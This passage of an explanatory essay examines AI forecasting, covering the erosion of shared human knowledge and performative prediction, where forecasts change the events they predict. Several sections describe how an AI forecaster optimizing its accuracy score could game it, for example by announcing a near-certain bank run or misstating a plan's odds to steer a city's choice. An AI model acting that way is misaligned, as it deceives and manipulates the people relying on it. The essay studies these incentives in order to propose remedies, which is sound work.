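The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the basic model, AI supplies no general knowledge and doesn't help people pool what they know, and advice about your own situation is useless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find similar results when AI does help people pool knowledge. If AI can generate some useful data without people, general knowledge still declines, but not to zero.

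*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and points out that the result depends largely on how much people cut back on learning, which nobody has measured. It also notes that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model is identical and never overlaps with the next. Real societies have older people who can pass on what they know, and some people who will keep learning however good the AI gets.

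Early evidence suggests that people contribute less in public when AI can answer their questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies don't show that society knows less, since some of the missing posts may have repeated older ones.

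The model only partly fits forecasting, because it is about AI advice on personal circumstances, while many AI forecasts are about public events. But the assumption that AI depends on people for general knowledge is more plausible for forecasts than for some other subjects. An AI system may be able to discover a new theorem by reasoning, but it can't work out how many people caught a cold last winter that way.

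### Benefits of sharing a good forecast

Whether shared AI forecasts are harmful depends on what they replace. Many people get their expectations from the same few headlines and pundits, so their errors are already correlated. If a popular pundit's typical error is 12% and everyone switches to an AI forecaster with an error of 6%, the typical error halves and people's errors are hardly more correlated than before.

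Cheap AI forecasts also reach organizations that had none, such as a small charity that could never afford to hire superforecasters. The charity probably wasn't contributing an independent forecast before, so society loses little when the charity relies on the AI.

AI forecasts could even increase the reward for new information. If everyone already has a good summary of what is public, the only way to do better is to find out something that isn't public. An AI forecaster can also help people decide what to look for, because they can rerun a forecast with different answers to an open question and see which answer would change the forecast most. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the damage to newspapers and other public sources, because the benefits go mainly to people who can profit from keeping a discovery to themselves, at least for a while.

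### Remedies

The most drastic remedy, from Acemoglu and colleagues' model, is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. This is the best policy in the model, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper. It seems hard to justify for forecasts at present, because it would immediately make people's decisions worse to prevent a collapse that depends on a quantity nobody has measured. In the same model, better pooling of human knowledge always makes people better off, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also recommends this.

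Using a variety of forecasters has fewer drawbacks, but the forecasters need to make different mistakes. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a typical error of 6, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of 4.26. Adding another 100 systems of the same kind would reduce this only to 4.25. Adding a single panel of people instead would reduce it to about 3.5, if the panel also had a typical error of 6, its mistakes were unrelated to those of the AI systems, and its forecast got a third of the weight in the average.

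This is a good argument for paying some people to keep forecasting without AI, at least until they have recorded their first answer. The panels don't have to be large. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, ten forecasters are worth about five independent ones, and 100 only about nine. Publishing the members' evidence as well as their numbers would help others see what the AI systems missed.

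AI systems can also differ in the data they are trained on. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a single global system for combining people's knowledge with local ones trained on nearby or specialized data. In their model, replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. A forecaster trained on a region's own farm reports might therefore be worth keeping even if a global system has a better average score.

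None of these forecasters can make up for data that nobody collects, so governments and foundations will probably have to pay to collect some of it. For example, a monthly survey of 10,000 randomly chosen Americans could supply the missing national count of colds. If 10% of them had a cold, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, easily small enough to detect a fall to 5%.

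## Forecasts that change the events they predict

A forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. This effect can get stronger as trust in the forecaster grows. It also makes the forecaster's track record harder to interpret, because a forecast can come true by causing the event, or look wrong because it helped people prevent it.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

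In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their reactions would change the outcome. Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that if enough drivers take the route an app predicts will be fastest, they cause a traffic jam on it. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumor that it is failing, and he called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

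Morgenstern was too pessimistic. Let R(p) be the chance of an event after people have read a forecast of p and reacted to it. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people read and believe it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists as long as R has no sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. Because R has no jumps, its graph is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting chance.

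For example, suppose health officials take more precautions when the forecast chance of an outbreak is higher, so that a forecast of p leads to an actual chance of R(p) = 90% − 0.8p. A forecast of 0% leads to a 90% chance of an outbreak, and a forecast of 100% leads to a 10% chance. Only a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, because it leads to a 50% chance.

If people's response to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and they assume that distancing always works. The officials then prevent the wave if the forecast is above 50%, and otherwise it happens.

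Even here, a forecaster can be right on average. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that however people react, a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that are close to calibrated, if necessary by choosing partly at random. In the Covid example, the forecaster could switch randomly between 49% and 51%, and a wave would follow about half the time. But a hospital couldn't plan its staffing with these forecasts. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

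### A bank run with two right answers

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10%. If the forecast is 97%, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance is 97%. Either forecast would be honest, because each matches the chance of a run once it is published.

The expected Brier score of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.029 for the 97% forecast. Lower scores are better, so a system optimized only for accuracy does better by announcing a 97% chance of a run. Other standard scoring rules have the same flaw, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. After many such announcements, the system would have an excellent record that didn't show it had caused the runs.

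Two different forecasts for the bank can both be right only because so many depositors believe the forecast. If only one depositor in a hundred read the newspaper, a forecast of 97% would be wrong. In general, only one forecast is self-consistent if adding 10 points to the forecast always moves the event's chance by less than 10 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that a forecaster's influence depends on its reach and authority, and AI forecasters may gain a lot of both. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that people who would dismiss an 11% forecast from a person as falsely precise will probably accept it from an AI. He also expects AI forecasts to gain acceptance because an AI forecaster is a branded product that everyone can use, while a famous human forecaster has limited time.

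A forecast with few readers can still change an event if those readers control the outcome. Alexander got low AI forecasts for a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI. If his movement had believed them and given up, the treaty could have become less likely.

### What accuracy rewards

Rewarding accuracy can encourage a forecaster to announce the wrong number even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Suppose that forecast is 30%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the event's chance by 2 points. Announcing 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.210. Announcing 23% lowers the event's chance to about 29% and improves the score to 0.207. The forecaster gains slightly by giving a number that is too low, because this makes the event a little easier to predict.

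Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it is an extreme like 0% or 100%. In their version of the bank run, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, but a forecaster optimizing its Brier score would announce 100%. That announcement makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90% (lower is better).

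Researchers have found a partial solution for yes-or-no questions. If we know a limit on how strongly forecasts can affect the event, we can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to a self-consistent one. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule also favors one of them. With three or more possible outcomes, the researchers proved that no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth.

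These theorems concern a forecaster that accounts for its influence on events and uses it to get a better score. Today's AI forecasters probably have little incentive to behave this way, since builders mostly develop and test them on past questions, where a forecast can't change the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it could still happen. For example, competition could favor systems that happen to influence events, even if nobody intended it. If a company kept whichever version scored best on live questions, it might select for influence as well as skill.

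### Possible remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train a system as if its forecast had no effect, publish the forecast, observe what happens and train it again. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, without giving the system a preference for one over another. But which forecast people get depends on the starting point. In their bank example, a system that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%, which is worse for depositors.

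We could also ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that we do read it, so the answer is about a different situation from the one we are in. This is a good objection for a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive the week. It is weaker for a health official, who may want to know how bad an outbreak would be if nobody reacted.

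Heitzig would rather have the system report a range, using a rule chosen in advance. He gives the example of a startup for which a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would each prove accurate if published, because investors would read it and react. By picking one of these numbers, the system would make a decision about the founder's future that nothing in the question justifies. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, his rule gives a range from the event's chance with no forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated asking would lead to, meaning one that stays accurate after people react to it.

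In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, if the chance of a run were 20% with no forecast, this range would be 10 to 20%, which leaves out the possible panic at 90%. Heitzig also proposes a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, which here would span 10 to 90%. That range shows the danger but gives depositors little guidance, and some would withdraw their money to be safe.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as the expected number of Covid cases with and without social distancing. If the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, both forecasts stay right whatever officials decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

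But a forecaster can still manipulate the decision. Hudson discusses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a city choosing between two plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B has a 25% chance. If the system reports these probabilities, the city chooses plan A and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead reports a 20% chance for plan A, the city chooses plan B and the system's expected score is about 0.19. The city gets the worse plan and doesn't discover that the forecast was false, because it never tries plan A.

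Basing part of the system's reward on whether the chosen plan worked would reduce its incentive to give dishonest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues show that combining such a reward with an accuracy score can produce honest forecasts, but someone then has to put a value on every possible outcome. Assigning these values is easy for a single goal but becomes hard when the city has to weigh jobs against noise and clean air.

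Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each one by how much it beats the others. Steering the city toward plan B makes forecasting easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage by doing it. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing a plan, the city chooses the best one and gets honest forecasts about it. The forecasts for the other plans may be less reliable.

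The proof makes the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models that could gain by influencing the choice became more accurate about the actions the simulated user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Under competitive scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Metaculus' score for comparing bots with professionals is also relative, so this remedy would not be hard to adopt. It is still unclear whether it works for forecasters with different information.

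### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecaster's record gets worse. Suppose 100 cities each face an 80% chance of an outbreak, precautions would cut that to 20%, and officials take them only if the forecast is above 50%.

| Forecast | Do officials act? | Expected outbreaks | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 20 | 0.52 |
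| 50% | No | 80 | 0.25 |
| 20% | No | 80 | 0.52 |

The forecaster whose warnings prevent 60 outbreaks gets the same terrible score as the one who wrongly tells everyone not to worry. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a much better score without helping anyone. If governments bought forecasts by Brier score alone, they would drop the forecaster who had done the most good. The same problem can affect schools trying to identify students likely to drop out. If teachers help the students with the highest forecast risk, fewer of them drop out than the system predicted, so its forecasts look exaggerated.

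A conditional forecast avoids most of this. The forecaster could say that the chance of an outbreak is 80% without precautions and 20% with them. If officials then act, the forecaster's expected score is 0.16. But the officials acted because of the 80% forecast, which can't be tested unless similar cities take no precautions. Boeken and colleagues also mention a simpler approach from Covid forecasting: score only forecasts for the near future, before new policies can have much effect. This keeps the score fair, but it leaves out forecasts made early enough for people to act on, which are the most useful warnings.

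### Do election forecasts keep people at home?

Simon's 1954 paper was about elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. A forecast may also affect whether people vote at all. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain about the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. A Pew Research Center summary, *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*, reports that people voted less in an economic game when the forecast probability was very high or very low.

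If a candidate is forecast to get 52% of the vote and the typical error of such forecasts is 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes that 84% for the candidate's share of the vote may expect a landslide and decide that one more vote won't matter.

After the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton said that people had apologized to her for not voting because they thought she didn't need them. This led to a public argument about how much the forecasts had mattered. *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* replies to criticism from FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its election forecasts. It concedes that the research can't definitively say whether forecasts were decisive in 2016, but maintains that probabilities had different effects from forecasts of vote share.

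This seems reasonable. A game leaves out many reasons why people vote, such as a sense of duty or the other contests on the ballot. Lower turnout also has to affect one side more than the other to change the result. A lead of 52% to 48% disappears if about 8% of the leader's supporters stay home and none of the opponent's do. That would be a huge effect for a forecast. In a state where the lead is 50.4% to 49.6%, it takes only 1.6%. Westwood and colleagues found that such forecasts were especially prominent in media with liberal audiences, so an uneven effect is at least possible.

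### Who controls the forecaster?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* that prediction is an exercise of power. Harford quotes her as saying that you can be certain of a person's whereabouts tomorrow only if you "make them be there". Many forecasts are useful without being certain or controlling anyone, but the bank run shows that a forecaster with enough influence can become more accurate by making people's behavior more predictable. A lender can do this without publishing anything. If it forecasts that you won't repay a loan and therefore charges you a higher interest rate, you become more likely to default.

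Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would control highly accurate forecasters. A company that owned one could profit more simply by trading on its forecasts than by steering society. Alexander met the founder of one forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another founder who said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Profits like these are evidence of skill. But a company that both sells forecasts and trades on them may want to keep the best ones for itself, or trade before its customers see them.

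It could also publish a false forecast. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and the event has a 40% chance. The company buys 100,000 contracts and then announces a 60% chance. If the price rises to 50 cents, it can sell them for a profit of $10,000. The false forecast worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04 on that question, but by only 0.00008 on average over a record of 500 questions, so nobody would notice. Nothing in Alexander's account suggests that either company has done this. He argues that AI forecasters, unlike traders on prediction markets, aren't after your money, which is true of the software but may not be true of the company that owns it.

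Alexander expects competition to solve most of these problems. He accepts that a company might build a biased forecaster, or that a government might force one on it. But if hundreds of AI agents bet against each other, a biased one will lose money, and people can use the market price without trusting any single company. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result that supports him. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most power to influence its users, and competition between just two companies with interchangeable services reduces that power to zero.

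Real forecasters aren't interchangeable, though, and people may stick with a familiar brand. Competition also helps little if forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If five of them use the same misleading article and all announce a 97% chance of a bank run, depositors will be more frightened than if only one did. A market price is a public forecast, so it can start a run too.

Self-dealing would be harder if companies published every forecast with the time it was made, along with their own trades, because customers could see whether a company had traded first or bet against its own advice. An even simpler rule would ban companies from trading on a question until some time after they publish a forecast on it.

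Even a complete record would not show whether a forecaster had predicted events or caused them. To find out, a company could make forecasts for several hundred similar events, such as product launches, and publish a randomly chosen half. If outcomes in the two halves differed by more than chance would explain, publication must have had an effect. No one can run this test on a national election, because there is no second election in which the forecast stays secret.
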